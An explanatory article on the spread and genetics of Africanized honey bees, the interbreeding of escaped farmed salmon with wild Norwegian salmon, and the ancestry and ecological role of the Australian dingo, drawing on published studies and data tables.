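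There is also a dispute about whether Kerr's programme spread the bees deliberately. Kerr admitted giving beekeepers 20 African queens, mated with Italian drones, between 1957 and 1960, but said that 15 died naturally and the beekeepers killed the rest. Drumond and colleagues found no record of him distributing any others. The 20 queens could still have helped the bees spread, because their sons could have mated before the queens died. But many beekeepers were then destroying every Africanized swarm they found, so the bees probably did most of the early spreading on their own. Beekeepers who later accepted the bees carried hives to new places.

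### Why the African type spread

A honey bee colony reproduces by swarming. The queen flies off with some of the workers to start a new nest, and a daughter takes over the old one. Africanized colonies develop faster than European ones and swarm more often. They also collect more pollen relative to nectar, and pollen provides the protein for feeding the young. If 26 colonies and their descendants each produced one surviving daughter colony a year, there would be about 27,000 colonies after ten years. If each produced one every three years, there would be about 460.

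African colonies also readily abandon their nests when food runs short or predators attack, a behavior beekeepers call absconding. The beekeeper loses the colony, but the colony may do better in its new location. Morse's students saw African bees signal a long-distance move with a dance that nobody had seen in European bees.

Africanized bees also spread through mating. Queens mate in flight, and Africanized colonies put proportionally more of their resources into male drones. If half the colonies in a district are Africanized and each produces twice as many drones as a European colony, two-thirds of the drones in the air are Africanized. A young European queen is then likely to mate with several of them, and her hive becomes partly Africanized without any swarm moving in. Small Africanized swarms also sometimes enter a European colony and replace its queen with their own, but it is hard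 to say how much these takeovers added to the spread.

*Varroa* mites, which spread in Arizona and Texas in the 1990s, probably also sped up the replacement of feral European colonies there, since Africanized bees are less susceptible to them.

The bees advanced an estimated 300 to 500 km a year, three to five times as fast as Australia's rabbits. On 15 October 1990 people found the first swarm known to have reached Texas naturally. Texas is roughly 7,700 km from Rio Claro, so the average over 33 years was about 230 km a year, and the front must have moved more slowly than the estimates for part of the way. The replacement of existing feral bees also lagged behind the front. *Africanization of a feral honey bee (Apis mellifera) population in South Texas* describes earlier work in Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, where feral bees showed very little African maternal ancestry in 1989, three years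 after Africanized bees reached the country. By 1998 most of their genes were African.

Governments tried and failed to stop the advance. In southern Mexico in 1987, teams with American funding set out baited hives to catch and kill swarms. Morse, who was working there, concluded that a great number of swarms flew over the hives. Meanwhile, some Mexican beekeepers were catching swarms to stock their own hives.

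### Where the bees stalled

Calfee, Agra and colleagues (2020), in *Selection and hybridization shaped the rapid spread of African honey bee ancestry*, netted foraging bees along two north–south routes, one in California and one in Argentina. They sequenced 278 bees, added 35 genomes from earlier work, and estimated how much of each bee's DNA was African. In Argentina the share fell from 77% in the north to under 5% in Buenos Aires Province. In California it fell from 42% in the south to about zero at Davis, near Sacramento.

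The midpoints of the two transitions lie at 32.3° south and 32.7° north, about the latitude of San Diego. Bees had to travel more than five times as far to reach the northern midpoint as the southern one. If distance from Rio Claro had set the limit, the two transitions would be at very different latitudes, so climate is a much better explanation.

Winter is the most likely barrier to their spread. Africanized bees from the tropics survive winter poorly in places where European bees thrive. They have smaller bodies and higher metabolic rates, and colonies that gather pollen rather than nectar may store too little honey to keep warm. But Calfee and colleagues could not identify which feature of climate matters, because latitude predicted ancestry better than average temperature, winter temperature or rainfall did.

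The change from African to European ancestry is gradual. In South America it takes place over about 960 km for a typical stretch of DNA and about 555 km for the sharpest. A single gene that decided whether bees survived the winter should change over a much shorter distance than the rest of the genome, but Calfee and colleagues found no such gene. They infer that many genes with small effects limit the bees' range, and that many genes also gave the African type its advantage in the tropics.

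Some places in the genome did show signs of natural selection. African ancestry was unusually common at 13 places on both continents, 11 of them close together on one chromosome. At the strongest of these, it had spread hundreds of kilometres beyond the midpoints. In South America, selection had also favoured western European ancestry in one large region of the genome. None of the favoured regions overlapped the three that earlier crosses had linked to stinging. Fierce defence may therefore have done little to help the bees spread, although a test that looks for unusually strong signals could miss a weak effect.

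Although few colonies escaped, the bees did not lack genetic variety, because they kept mating with European bees as they advanced. Their genomes show a good deal more European ancestry than Morse estimated when he put the bees at the front at more than 97% African. Even in Brazil, African ancestry averages 84%. The two transition zones contain every degree of mixture, and Calfee and colleagues warn that a bee's ancestry does not reliably indicate how its colony will behave. Their samples come from a few recent years, so they cannot show whether the zones are still moving. A warming climate could shift the zones towards the poles.

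### How dangerous are they?

Africanized bees are more dangerous than European bees because they sting in greater numbers; their venom is no stronger. Their colonies respond to a disturbance faster and chase an intruder farther, sometimes for more than 90 metres. EBSCO reports that most victims were trapped or otherwise unable to run away.

Counts of the people killed by Africanized bees are unreliable. Kerr told Coelho that deaths in Brazil rose from 120 a year to 180, apparently counting all deaths from stings. Some years after the escape, Time reported that the bees had killed ten people and hundreds of cattle and horses. EBSCO puts human casualties since 1957 in the hundreds, but 60 extra deaths a year would have passed a thousand within 17 years, so Kerr's figure may be too high. Even if it is right, the average person's risk was small, because Brazil had more than 70 million people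 and the increase came to less than one death per million a year. The risk was much greater for people who worked near hives and for penned animals, which could not get away.

Politics worsened the bees' reputation. According to Morse, Brazil's military government, which took power in 1964, publicised stinging incidents to discredit Kerr, who had criticised it, and blamed his bees even for stings by wasps. Morse traces the first use of "killer bees" in the American press to a 1965 issue of Time that repeated a Brazilian military press release.

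### How Brazilian beekeepers came to prefer them

Before 1957, Brazilians commonly kept bees in back gardens, close to houses and livestock, but this became dangerous. Lenhart Schirmer, from a prominent beekeeping family in southern Brazil, had 600 hives in the late 1960s and hoped to become one of the country's largest producers. He moved his apiaries far from people and animals and wore two sets of overalls, but in 1969 he paid off his workers and sold everything.

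The beekeepers who carried on changed how they worked. Kerr and his colleagues in Ribeirão Preto taught them to:

- keep apiaries well away from houses, henhouses and stables;
- put each hive on its own stand, so that opening one does not disturb the next;
- use bigger smokers, and always wear overalls, boots, veils and gloves;
- rear new queens from the most productive, gentle and disease-resistant colonies.

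Kerr's group also tried to make the bees gentler by breeding Italian genes into the population. They bought 20 Italian queens, reared 25,000 daughter queens and placed them in strong colonies, about 18,000 of which accepted them and produced Italian drones. The bees became gentler, but Kerr said beekeepers lost interest when they saw that the gentle bees made only a third to a half as much honey. He partly blamed *Varroa* mites, which weakened the Italian colonies.

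Lionel Gonçalves, one of Kerr's colleagues, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that Brazil's annual honey output had risen from about 6,500 tons before the African bees arrived to 40,000 tons. The bees were not the only reason, since a 1990 US government report quoted by Morse credited good weather and a growing number of producers. But much of the growth was in the north, where European bees had never become established in large numbers, so the African bees probably made a large difference there.

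It is less clear how much better they are at producing honey. In 1965, Time put the African bee's advantage at 30%, far below Kerr's two or three times, and EBSCO says that Africanized bees make less honey on average than European ones. Climate may explain some of the disagreement, since a bee suited to the tropics may not do well elsewhere. Brazilian beekeepers' preference for Africanized bees also partly reflects who was left, since people like Schirmer had already given up.

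Many of the traits that made the bees productive in the tropics also made them hard to manage. A colony that raises young quickly soon has a large workforce, but it also fills its hive and swarms. A colony that absconds, or abandons its hive, when food runs out may survive a drought, but the beekeeper loses it. In 1957 Kerr counted only aggressiveness as a serious fault, but the bees went on to spread across two continents by swarming and absconding.

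### The gentle bees of Puerto Rico

Africanized bees can lose their aggressiveness while keeping other African traits. They were highly aggressive when they reached Puerto Rico in 1994. By 2006, about 12 bee generations later, they were about as gentle as European bees, but they were still small, removed *Varroa* mites and reared queens quickly. This is much the combination that Kerr had wanted.

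Avalos, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *A soft selective sweep during rapid evolution of gentle behaviour*, sequenced 30 drones each from Puerto Rico, Mexico and a European stock in Illinois. In the Puerto Rican bees, they found 128 stretches of DNA that showed signs of recent selection and resembled the European version. In most of these stretches, several variants had become common together and none had completely taken over, a pattern geneticists call a soft sweep. Because they searched only for DNA that resembled the European version, they would have missed genes that made the island's bees gentle in some other way.

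Avalos and colleagues think people were the main reason Puerto Rico's Africanized bees became gentle. The island is densely populated, and its residents probably destroyed the fiercest colonies. Genetti and Corbett-Detig (2025), in *Signals of Ancestry-Specific Selection in Gentle Africanized Honey Bees*, add that the government had a plan to eliminate aggressive hives. Nobody chose which queens and drones mated, so this was the weak form of artificial selection, like culling deer. Brazilians also destroyed swarms, but new ones could fly in from the surrounding country. Puerto Rico is too remote for that. The island also lacks the large predators that attack colonies elsewhere, so gentleness was less of a disadvantage there.

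The founding bees may have happened to carry many gene variants for gentleness, but reports from the time describe them as aggressive. A stronger rival explanation is that they mated with European bees already on the island, as *Gentle Africanized bees on an oceanic island* suggests. Avalos and colleagues found no sign of this in the genomes. But Genetti and Corbett-Detig reanalysed DNA from the same Puerto Rican bees and estimated that their ancestry was about 65% European, compared with 47% for Africanized bees from the mainland. They thought a recent influx of European genes was possible. They also found 14 regions of the genome where selection had favoured European ancestry, only one of which matched a region from the earlier study.

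It is therefore still unclear which genes made the bees gentler, and how much of the gentleness came from European bees on the island. With only one such island to study, researchers also cannot separate the effects of culling, isolation and missing predators. Neither genome study measured honey yields, so it is not yet known whether Puerto Rico's bees are as productive as the ones Kerr set out to breed.

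## What do escaped farmed salmon do to wild salmon?

Unlike Africanized bees, escaped farmed salmon rarely establish populations of their own. They do their genetic damage by breeding with wild salmon. A wild Atlantic salmon hatches in a river, leaves for the sea after a year or more, and usually returns to the same river to spawn, so each river's population can adapt to local conditions. Farmed salmon that swim up the river bring genes that breeders selected for life in a cage.

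### Bred for the cage

Breeders began selecting Atlantic salmon in the early 1970s, first for fast growth and later for late maturity, disease resistance and flesh quality. They select for late maturity because a salmon that matures early puts its energy into eggs or sperm instead of meat. Glover, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the Consequences of Domestication‐Introgression in Wild Populations Using Genetic Markers*, note that ten or more generations of breeding have also changed traits that nobody selected for, such as vulnerability to predators. According to an estimate in *Assessing risks of invasion through gamete performance*, more than 95% of the world's adult Atlantic salmon are domesticated, so even if only a small share of farmed fish escape, they can outnumber the wild salmon in a river.

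Salmon escape when storms damage cages, nets tear or workers handle the fish. Hatcheries can also lose young fish. The Norwegian fisheries directorate, Fiskeridirektoratet (2026), received 223 escape reports in 2025 and attributes several of the largest escapes to technical faults. Routine work can also cause large escapes. In October 2022, about 35,000 salmon escaped from a farm at Vadheim in western Norway after a slaughter vessel's propeller caught a net and tore two large holes in it.

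Official figures probably understate how many salmon escape. *A common garden design reveals population‐specific variability in potential impacts of hybridization* reports that many escapes go unreported, although most salmon-farming countries require farmers to report them. Farmers may also not know how many fish they had. Moberg (2025), in a presentation for the directorate, lists causes of counting errors, including badly calibrated cameras, air bubbles and rough estimates of how many fish died in the pen. In a pen of 100,000 salmon, a 1% error is 1,000 fish, so a small escape may not show up in the farm's records.

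Counting escapees in rivers avoids this problem. *Single nucleotide polymorphisms to discriminate different classes of hybrid* reports that between 1989 and 2006, escapees averaged 38% of the salmon in Norway's coastal catches and 21% of those sampled in spawning areas.

### The Imsa and Burrishoole experiments

Escaped farmed salmon breed poorly. In the River Imsa in south-western Norway, Fleming and colleagues (2000) released mature farmed and wild salmon, kept other salmon out and let the fish spawn naturally. They then tracked the offspring until the survivors returned from the sea as adults. The farmed fish had less than a third of the wild fish's breeding success, and farmed males did worse than farmed females. Over the whole life cycle, farmed salmon were 16% as successful as wild ones. Competition from the farmed fish's young also cut the productivity of the wild population by more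 than 30%.

McGinnity and colleagues (2003) fertilised eggs by hand to exclude the effects of spawning behaviour, then planted them in the Burrishoole river system in western Ireland. They compared wild salmon, farmed salmon and several kinds of cross over two generations. From egg to returning adult, farmed salmon were only 2% as successful as wild ones, while fish with three wild grandparents and one farmed grandparent were 89% as successful. Farmed and hybrid young grew faster than wild young and displaced them from parts of the stream.

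*An extensive common‐garden study with domesticated and wild Atlantic salmon* warns against comparing the 16% from Imsa directly with the 2% from Burrishoole, because the Imsa figure starts with adults that still had to win mates and the Burrishoole figure starts with eggs. Most of the Imsa handicap arose at spawning. If the farmed fish had less than a third of the breeding success of wild fish and ended up with 16% overall, their young must have survived at least about half as well as wild young. In the paper's own experiment, in Norway's River Guddalselva, farmed fish had 21% or 30% of the lifetime success of wild fish from egg to returning adult, depending on the data used. All three experiments found a large handicap, but its size varies a lot between rivers and probably between farm strains.

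*Assessing risks of invasion through gamete performance* found that the eggs and sperm of farmed salmon work as well as those of wild salmon, so they don't explain the handicap. An escapee that does spawn can therefore leave young.

### How farmed ancestry builds up

Suppose escapees make up 10% of the salmon on a spawning ground, with equal numbers of males and females. Glover and colleagues assume, from earlier experiments, that a farmed female is 30% as successful at spawning as a wild one, and a farmed male only 5%. Out of every 100 females, the 10 farmed ones are then equivalent to 3 wild ones, alongside 90 actual wild ones, so farmed mothers produce 3 ÷ 93, or 3.2%, of the young. Farmed fathers produce 0.5 ÷ 90.5, or 0.6%. Each parent supplies half of a fish's genes, so farmed ancestry in the next generation is the average of the two, 1.9%.

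If the same share of escapees arrives in every generation, farmed ancestry accumulates. After *n* generations it is 1 − (1 − 0.019)ⁿ. This ignores the poor survival of the escapees' descendants. If natural selection removed 60% of each new batch of farmed genes, which is only an illustrative figure, ancestry would rise by about 0.76% a generation instead:

| Generation | Farmed ancestry, all young survive equally | Farmed ancestry, 60% of new farmed genes lost |
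|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 7.3% |

Glover and colleagues did this in far more detail. They simulated individual salmon in a population like that of the River Etne in western Norway, with 60 genes that affect traits such as growth and survival. After 50 years, or about ten generations, with 10% escapees, the simulated fish had 6.7% farmed ancestry. The researchers then stopped the escapes for another 50 years:

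| Escapees among spawners | Farmed ancestry after 50 years | Farmed ancestry 50 years after escapes stop | Adults returning in year 1 | Adults in year 50 | Adults in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 1,736 | 1,714 | 1,817 |
| 10% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 1,696 | 1,547 | 1,678 |
| 25% | 16.4% | 14.8% | 1,759 | 1,406 | 1,526 |

With 25% escapees, the population fell by a fifth and then recovered only about a third of the loss. Overall farmed ancestry hardly declined after the escapes stopped, because most genes have too little effect on survival for natural selection to remove the farmed versions. It did decline at the genes that affect survival most, falling from 4.8% to 1.9% during the recovery in the case with 10% escapees. A population can therefore regain much of its health while still carrying plenty of farmed DNA, so a genetic survey is a better record of past interbreeding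 than of present harm.

The simulation may exaggerate the fall in numbers. It assumes that fish with farmed ancestry survive less well at sea, and Glover and colleagues say the field evidence for this is inconsistent. The figures for spawning success are also old, and escapees that have spent longer in the wild probably spawn more successfully.

### Farmed ancestry in Norway's rivers

In *Widespread genetic introgression of escaped farmed Atlantic salmon in wild salmon populations* (2016), Karlsson, Diserud and colleagues used genetic markers to look for farmed ancestry in 147 Norwegian rivers, which held three-quarters of the country's wild spawners. In the 109 rivers with samples of at least 20 recent adults, farmed ancestry averaged 6.4%. The median was 2.3%, and a few rivers with much higher levels, up to 42.2%, raised the average. Farmed ancestry was statistically significant in 51 of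 the 109.

*Genetisk påvirkning fra rømt oppdrettslaks på ville laksebestander* (Diserud, 2023) assessed 239 wild salmon populations and reports no observed genetic change in 80, signs of weak change in 69, moderate change in 22 and large change in 68. The Norwegian Institute for Nature Research (NINA) summarises this as two thirds of populations affected, which includes the 69 with only signs of weak change. Researchers have firmly documented change in 90 populations, or 38%.

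The salmon in these rivers have also changed in size and age. Bolstad and colleagues (2021), in *Introgression from farmed escapees affects the full life cycle*, studied about 6,900 adults from 105 rivers. Fish with more farmed ancestry grew faster, migrated to sea younger and matured younger. The growth advantage is smaller in rivers than in hatcheries, partly because fast-growing young are more likely to die in the wild. *Introgression of domesticated salmon changes life history and phenology* also found that fish with more farmed ancestry returned to the Etne later in the season. Larger females lay more eggs, which partly makes up for the lost fish, but egg numbers still fell in Glover and colleagues' simulation.

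Good field evidence indicates that natural selection works against farmed ancestry. *Selection against individuals from genetic introgression of escaped farmed salmon* followed two year-classes of young salmon in Norway's River Alta and found that farmed ancestry declined over their first two years. After a single large escape in Newfoundland, *Extensive hybridization following a large escape of domesticated Atlantic salmon* found hybrid or purely farmed young in 17 of 18 rivers, where they made up 27.1% of the fish sampled. They were more common in small wild populations, and their share fell over the following years. A wild population can probably recover from one such escape, but Norwegian rivers have received escapees for decades.

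### Recent escapes and the response

In 2025 a storm damaged a cage at Mowi's Storvika site in Troms, northern Norway. According to Kanstad-Hanssen, Florø-Larsen and Jamtfall (2026), *Rømmingshendelse fra Mowi's lokalitet 23005 Storvika V*, 27,800 salmon averaging 5.5 kg escaped, and fishers recaptured just over 1,200 of them at sea, about 4%. Mowi, the world's largest salmon farmer, had offered a bounty of 500 kroner (€42) per fish, according to Diario UNO's *Escaparon 27.000 salmones y ahora su llegada a los ríos cambia todo*.

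Recapture went even worse the following year. Fish Farmer's *Mowi hit by large escape in northern Norway* (2026) reports that about 14,500 salmon were missing from another Mowi site, at Herøy in Nordland, and that a recapture net caught three. The directorate ordered Mowi to look for escapees in ten river systems and remove them. According to ABC Nyheter's *Rundt 58 tonn laks forsvant fra anlegg i Nordland* (2026), the directorate announced the escape on 29 June, more than seven weeks after Mowi discovered it.

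Fines take even longer. Aller Aqua, the company that ran the Vadheim farm, was still appealing against a fine of 5 million kroner when Norway's Supreme Court turned it down in 2026, according to Fish Farmer's *Fish feed company loses appeal over salmon escapes*. The salmon were sexually mature and diseased, and they escaped into a protected salmon fjord during the spawning season. The fine comes to about 143 kroner per escaped fish, less than a third of Mowi's bounty for catching one.

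Recent incidents in Iceland have involved small fish in tanks. An equipment failure at the farmer Kaldvik let salmon averaging 93 grams into a pond with a second barrier, and the company thinks it unlikely that any reached the sea (Fish Farmer's *Salmon farmer issues escape warning*). In December 2025, another farm lost several dozen young Arctic char, a relative of the salmon, when a tank overflowed. Baird Maritime's *Icelandic authorities launch probe into sightings of dead Arctic char in Westfjords* reports that the authorities learned of the escape from an anonymous tip about dead fish in a harbour, and that the farm had not activated its contingency plan. The case shows how easily a small escape can go unreported.

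Norway closed 33 rivers to salmon fishing in 2024, when wild salmon numbers reached a record low, and proposed closing 42 rivers and three fjords the next year. The closures were a response to the general shortage of wild salmon, not only to escapes. They may still limit interbreeding, because escapees face stiffer competition where there are more wild spawners, according to Norway's Institute of Marine Research.

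### Sterile fish, closed pens and removal

Karlsson and colleagues expect Norway's wild salmon to weaken further unless farms either lose far fewer fish or sterilise them (Mongabay's *Fish farm escapees are weakening Norwegian wild salmon genetics* (2016)). Hatcheries can produce sterile salmon by putting newly fertilised eggs under high pressure, which leaves the fish with three sets of chromosomes instead of two. This would stop farmed genes from spreading to wild salmon, but escaped fish could still spread disease and parasites. The main drawback is that sterile salmon tend to have more deformities and cope less well with warm or oxygen-poor water.

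Closed pens replace the net with a solid wall. Nordlaks, a farming company in northern Norway, received a closed sea tank in December 2025 and planned to start production in spring 2026, according to Fish Farmer's *Arctic salmon farmer results hit by ISA and algae blows*. Such tanks cost more to build and run than nets, because farmers have to pump water through them. But they can keep out most parasites, so farmers might recover some of the cost by treating the fish less often. Fish can still escape from them, as the Icelandic cases show.

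Removing escapees from rivers is already a common remedy, and the industry pays for much of it. A scheme funded by salmon farmers chose 49 rivers for this work in 2025, based on their past share of escapees and how vulnerable their wild salmon were. It also gave Havforskningsinstituttet 500,000 kroner that year towards removing escapees at the Etne, where staff use a trap to check salmon swimming upstream.

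According to the simulation, cutting the share of escapees from 10% to 5% would roughly halve farmed ancestry after 50 years, from 6.7% to 3.4%. Crews have to keep removing escapees for as long as farms lose fish. They can recognise an escapee by its body shape or scales, but its hybrid offspring are harder to identify because they grow up in the river and look much more like wild fish.

### Sea lice, warming and other causes

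The industry has a reasonable case that escapes are a shrinking problem. *Rekordlavt innslag av rømt fisk*, from Sjømat Norge, the main trade body for seafood companies, reports a record low share of escapees in the rivers that the removal scheme cleared in 2025. Independent surveys broadly agree. In Nordland that year, Statsforvalteren's *Drivtelling av gytefisk og rømt oppdrettsfisk i Nordland* put escapees at 2% of salmon on average before removal, and observers saw none in 9 of 19 rivers. In *Risikorapport norsk fiskeoppdrett 2025*, Grefsrud, Andersen and colleagues (2025) lowered their assessment of the risk of further genetic change in three of Norway's 13 production areas. They raised it in a fourth, where too few rivers were monitored for them to be confident.

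Averages can hide sudden local increases, though. In rivers around the Trondheimsfjord, escapees made up between 0.1% and 1.6% of catches from 2012 to 2023, then 10.2% in 2024, according to *Sportsfiske Trondheimsfjorden og Åfjord 2025* (2025). Weak returns of wild salmon that year may have raised the share, but they are unlikely to explain a rise of at least sixfold.

People also disagree about how many escapees are too many. Norwegian authorities treat a share of escapees above 10% as high risk. *Omfang og effekt av innkryssing av rømt oppdrettslaks i norsk villaks* (2023), from the food research institute Nofima, calls that limit somewhat arbitrary and points to an earlier proposal equivalent to 13.5%. Glover and colleagues conclude that the 10% limit gives wild salmon a high level of protection.

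Other causes have contributed to the decline of wild salmon. Vollset writes in *Hva lusemodellene ikke viser* that salmon have survived less well at sea since the 1970s, and that stocks in western and central Norway are doing worst. He names farming and climate change among the most important causes. In November 2026, News in English reported in *Sick salmon found in more rivers* that an illness first found in two rivers near Trondheim seemed to be spreading to others.

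However, sea lice, one of the biggest of these other causes, also come largely from farms. These parasites multiply on caged salmon and attack smolts swimming past on their way to the ocean. Grefsrud and colleagues rank the effect of lice on wild fish, together with poor welfare in the cages, as the industry's greatest challenge. They report that a marine heatwave in 2024 sharply increased the number of lice that farms released along much of the coast, so warming and farming make each other's effects worse.

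Lice and warm seas also make escapes more damaging, because they reduce the number of wild salmon. In the example above, 10 escapees among 90 wild salmon gave the next generation 1.9% farmed ancestry. If lice or poor conditions at sea halved the wild fish to 45, the same 10 escapees would give the next generation 3.7%.

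## Is the dingo still a feral animal?

The dingo is a free-living dog that ranges over most of mainland Australia, where it is the largest land predator. Its ancestors arrived with people more than 3,000 years ago. Dingoes breed with the dogs that Europeans brought from 1788, much as wild salmon in Norway's rivers breed with escaped farm salmon. Unlike the wild salmon, though, the dingo population is probably feral.

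A population descended from domesticated animals can be feral after three years or three thousand, so whether the dingo is feral depends on whether its ancestors were ever domesticated. Whether it also counts as a native animal is a separate question, which matters more to Australian law and farming.

### When dogs reached Australia

The shortest island-hopping route from South-East Asia to Australia crossed about 100 km of sea, so dogs almost certainly came by boat. Archaeologists long estimated that they arrived 5,000 to 4,000 years ago, based on charcoal from Madura Cave, on Australia's southern edge, plus an allowance for the time dingoes needed to spread from the north. But the charcoal and the deepest dingo bones came from different trenches, and the excavators had dug in layers 15 cm thick.

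*New dates on dingo bones from Madura Cave provide oldest firm evidence* (Balme, O'Connor and Fallon, 2018) reports dates taken directly from the bones, the oldest of which was between 3,348 and 3,081 years old. A bone from Koonalda Cave, also on the Nullarbor Plain, is nearly as old, according to *Dingoes, companions in life and death*. Balme and her co-authors think dogs landed only shortly before this, because Aboriginal people could have carried them quickly across the continent. They point out that cats covered 90% of Australia within about 70 years. But cats came ashore in several places, which may have given them an advantage that dingoes lacked. Archaeologists still need early dates from northern Australia, where the first dogs must have landed.

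Genetic estimates are often older than the dates from bones. In *Ancient genomes reveal over two thousand years of dingo population structure*, Souilmi, Wasef and colleagues (2024) date the common ancestors of the two main maternal lineages to roughly 3,000 to 8,000 years ago. This is compatible with the bone dates, since a lineage can start to diverge in Asia long before any of its members reach Australia by boat.

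Researchers in the same study tried to extract DNA from 42 old dingo specimens and obtained usable genome-wide data from nine, between 400 and 2,746 years old. Modern dingoes form a south-eastern and a north-western group, and this division already existed 2,000 years ago. Fences and culling therefore cannot have created it, though they may have sharpened it. Ancient dingoes from the coast of New South Wales were genetically closer to New Guinea singing dogs, a free-living highland population, than western ones were. Dogs may have arrived in two waves, or the coastal dingoes and singing dogs may have interbred about 2,300 to 2,600 years ago. The researchers could not tell which way the genes flowed.

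### Were the dingo's ancestors domesticated?

The strongest evidence that the dingo's ancestors were domesticated is that they were already dogs, which split from wolves at least 15,000 years ago. *Genomic regions under selection in the feralization of the dingoes* compared 109 animals and found that dingoes and singing dogs clustered well apart from wolves. Their closest relatives among the other dogs were village dogs from Indonesia, followed by dogs from southern East Asia. In 2022 Matt Field and colleagues compared the genome of a desert dingo with those of modern breeds and concluded that dingoes branched off early from the line that led to those breeds.

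The dingo's ancestors may have branched off from other dogs before people closely controlled dogs' breeding. Souilmi and colleagues call the dingo a "protodog" that escaped the intensive selection behind modern breeds. One result appears in *AMY2B*, a gene that makes a starch-digesting enzyme. Most wolves have two copies. Dogs gained more as they came to eat farmers' leftovers, and modern breeds have up to 34, according to *The Australian dingo*. *Diet adaptation in dog reflects spread of prehistoric agriculture* found a median of 11 copies in dogs from regions with prehistoric farming and three in dogs from elsewhere. It found that 22 dingoes had only two copies each. Each extra copy raises the enzyme's activity by an estimated 5.4%, so a dog with 11 copies would have at least half again as much enzyme activity as a dingo.

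This is weak evidence about domestication, though it is good evidence about diet. *Genome Sequencing Highlights the Dynamic Early History of Dogs* found only three or four copies in the Siberian husky, a clearly domesticated breed. The Arctic people who bred huskies were hunters, so their dogs ate little starch.

The dingo's life with Aboriginal people does not settle the matter either. Dingoes lived in camps, and people sometimes buried them as they buried members of the community. Loukas Koungoulos, one of Souilmi's co-authors, says in ANU's *Ancient DNA study sheds new light on dingo ancestry* that dingoes at Curracurrang, near Sydney, lived with people as "tamed or domesticated animals". But if people raised pups from wild litters and the adults then left to breed freely, each generation would be tame without the population being domesticated. Burials show affection for the animals but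 do not establish whether people controlled their breeding.

"Feral" is the better description of the dingo, provided it means descent from lightly controlled village dogs and not from anything like a modern breed. The dingo would be a wild invader if the dogs that came by boat were only tamed, but this is less likely because they descended from domesticated dogs. Some zoologists avoid the question by treating the dingo as a separate species, *Canis dingo*.

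### The thylacine and the devil

Two marsupial predators, the thylacine (or Tasmanian tiger) and the Tasmanian devil, disappeared from mainland Australia around the time dingoes arrived. Both survived in Tasmania, which dingoes never reached. Dingoes could have killed them, hunted the same prey or eaten the carrion that devils depended on.

The dates are too close to show whether dingoes arrived before the thylacine and the devil died out on the mainland. A model cited by Balme and her co-authors puts the thylacine's extinction there at about 3,227 years ago and the devil's at about 3,179, each give or take about 50 years. The oldest Madura bone has a date range wide enough that the dingo could have lived up to about 180 years before the last mainland thylacine, or after both species had gone. Dingoes must have been in the north somewhat earlier, but nobody knows by how much.

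Climate is the main rival explanation. Much of the mainland became drier from about 5,000 years ago, with less reliable rain. Aboriginal people were also making more stone points for hunting from about 3,600 years ago, perhaps because food was harder to find. Tasmania is a poor control because it had more rain as well as no dingoes. But a drying trend that lasted thousands of years does not easily explain why two such different animals vanished almost together. A new competitor could explain that, perhaps by wiping out populations that drought and hunting had already reduced. Ashworth, in *Lifestyle of Australian dingo transformed after arrival of Europeans*, also describes a combination of causes as likely.

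If dingoes were the deciding cause, the two marsupials should have disappeared first in the north and last in the south. Archaeologists could test this by directly dating more bones of all three species.

### Do dingoes now protect small native animals?

After the thylacine disappeared from mainland Australia, the dingo became the top predator there. Ecologists including Mike Letnic and Christopher Johnson argue that it now protects small marsupials and native rodents. Dingoes eat kangaroos, which leaves more grass for small animals to hide in, and they kill or scare off the foxes and cats that hunt those animals. This kind of indirect effect is called a trophic cascade.

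Cairns, Crowther, Letnic and colleagues (2025) say in *Impacts of colonisation on dingoes are ‘written in their bones’* that kangaroo numbers rose sharply when Europeans killed dingoes. They add that ecosystems without dingoes lose small prey species, and that vegetation changes because animals eat more of it.

Much of the evidence comes from the dingo fence, a 5,614 km barrier meant to keep dingoes out of the sheep country of the south-east. Researchers can compare land on both sides that has nearly the same soil and rainfall. Letnic and others have reported fewer kangaroos and foxes, and more small native mammals, on the side where dingoes are common.

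Critics led by Benjamin Allen object that farmers have stocked, watered and hunted the two sides of the fence differently for decades, and that any of these differences could also affect grass and small mammals. Adding survey plots does not solve the problem, because there is still only one fence. Many surveys also count tracks along roads. If foxes avoid roads that dingoes use, the count will fall even if the number of foxes does not. Allen's group compared areas before and after poison baiting, and did not find that foxes and cats increased when people baited dingoes. Defenders of the cascade reply that such baiting may remove too few dingoes for too short a time, and that the same baits kill foxes.

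Comparisons across the fence are not experiments, but dingo numbers on its two sides have differed for long enough to change the vegetation. Baiting trials, which are experiments, may be too brief for that. Of the proposed effects, the one dingoes have on kangaroos is the easiest to accept, since dingoes eat them.

The link between dingoes and cat numbers is the weakest. Cats had spread over almost the whole continent by 1890, although dingoes were already there. Ashworth also reports that chemical traces in dingo remains suggest dingoes shifted to larger prey after colonisation, presumably because cats were taking the smaller animals. Dingoes might still reduce the number of cats without excluding them. A better test would be to return dingoes to some large fenced blocks, chosen at random, and keep them out of others for many years.

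### How much of a dingo is dog?

Until recently, most tests for dog ancestry used microsatellites, short repeated stretches of DNA, at about 23 places in the genome. A 2015 survey of 3,637 animals classed 54% as hybrids, including 99% of those in the south-east. *Genetic structure and common ancestry expose the dingo-dog hybrid myth* (Weeks, Kriesner and colleagues, 2024) attributes many of these hybrid results to the choice of reference animals. The "pure" dingoes used for comparison came mostly from western and central Australia, and researchers assumed that dingoes were the same everywhere. Ancient differences between south-eastern and western dingoes therefore looked like dog ancestry.

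*Genome-wide variant analyses reveal new patterns of admixture and population structure* (2023), by Kylie Cairns and colleagues, used many more markers and no fixed reference animals. It recognised at least five dingo populations and found far fewer hybrids. Newer studies that use ancient dingoes as the baseline have since moved the estimate part of the way back up:

| Study | Modern animals tested | Result |
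|---|---|---|
| 2015 microsatellite survey | 3,637 | 54% hybrids; 99% in the south-east |
| *Genome-wide variant analyses* (2023) | 307 | About 30% hybrids; 13% in Victoria |
| Weeks and colleagues (2024) | 380 | No evidence of dog ancestry |
| Scarsbrook and colleagues (2025) | 33 | About 12% dog ancestry in the south-east, none in the north-west |
| Souilmi and Ravishankar (2026) | 47 | 1.7% to 28.8% dog ancestry; 20% to 28% in the east |

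The first two rows count hybrid animals, while the last two give the share of an animal's DNA that came from dogs. If every dingo in a region had 12% dog ancestry, a strict test would classify them all as hybrids, even though each would be 88% dingo. Part of the dispute comes from mixing up the two measures.

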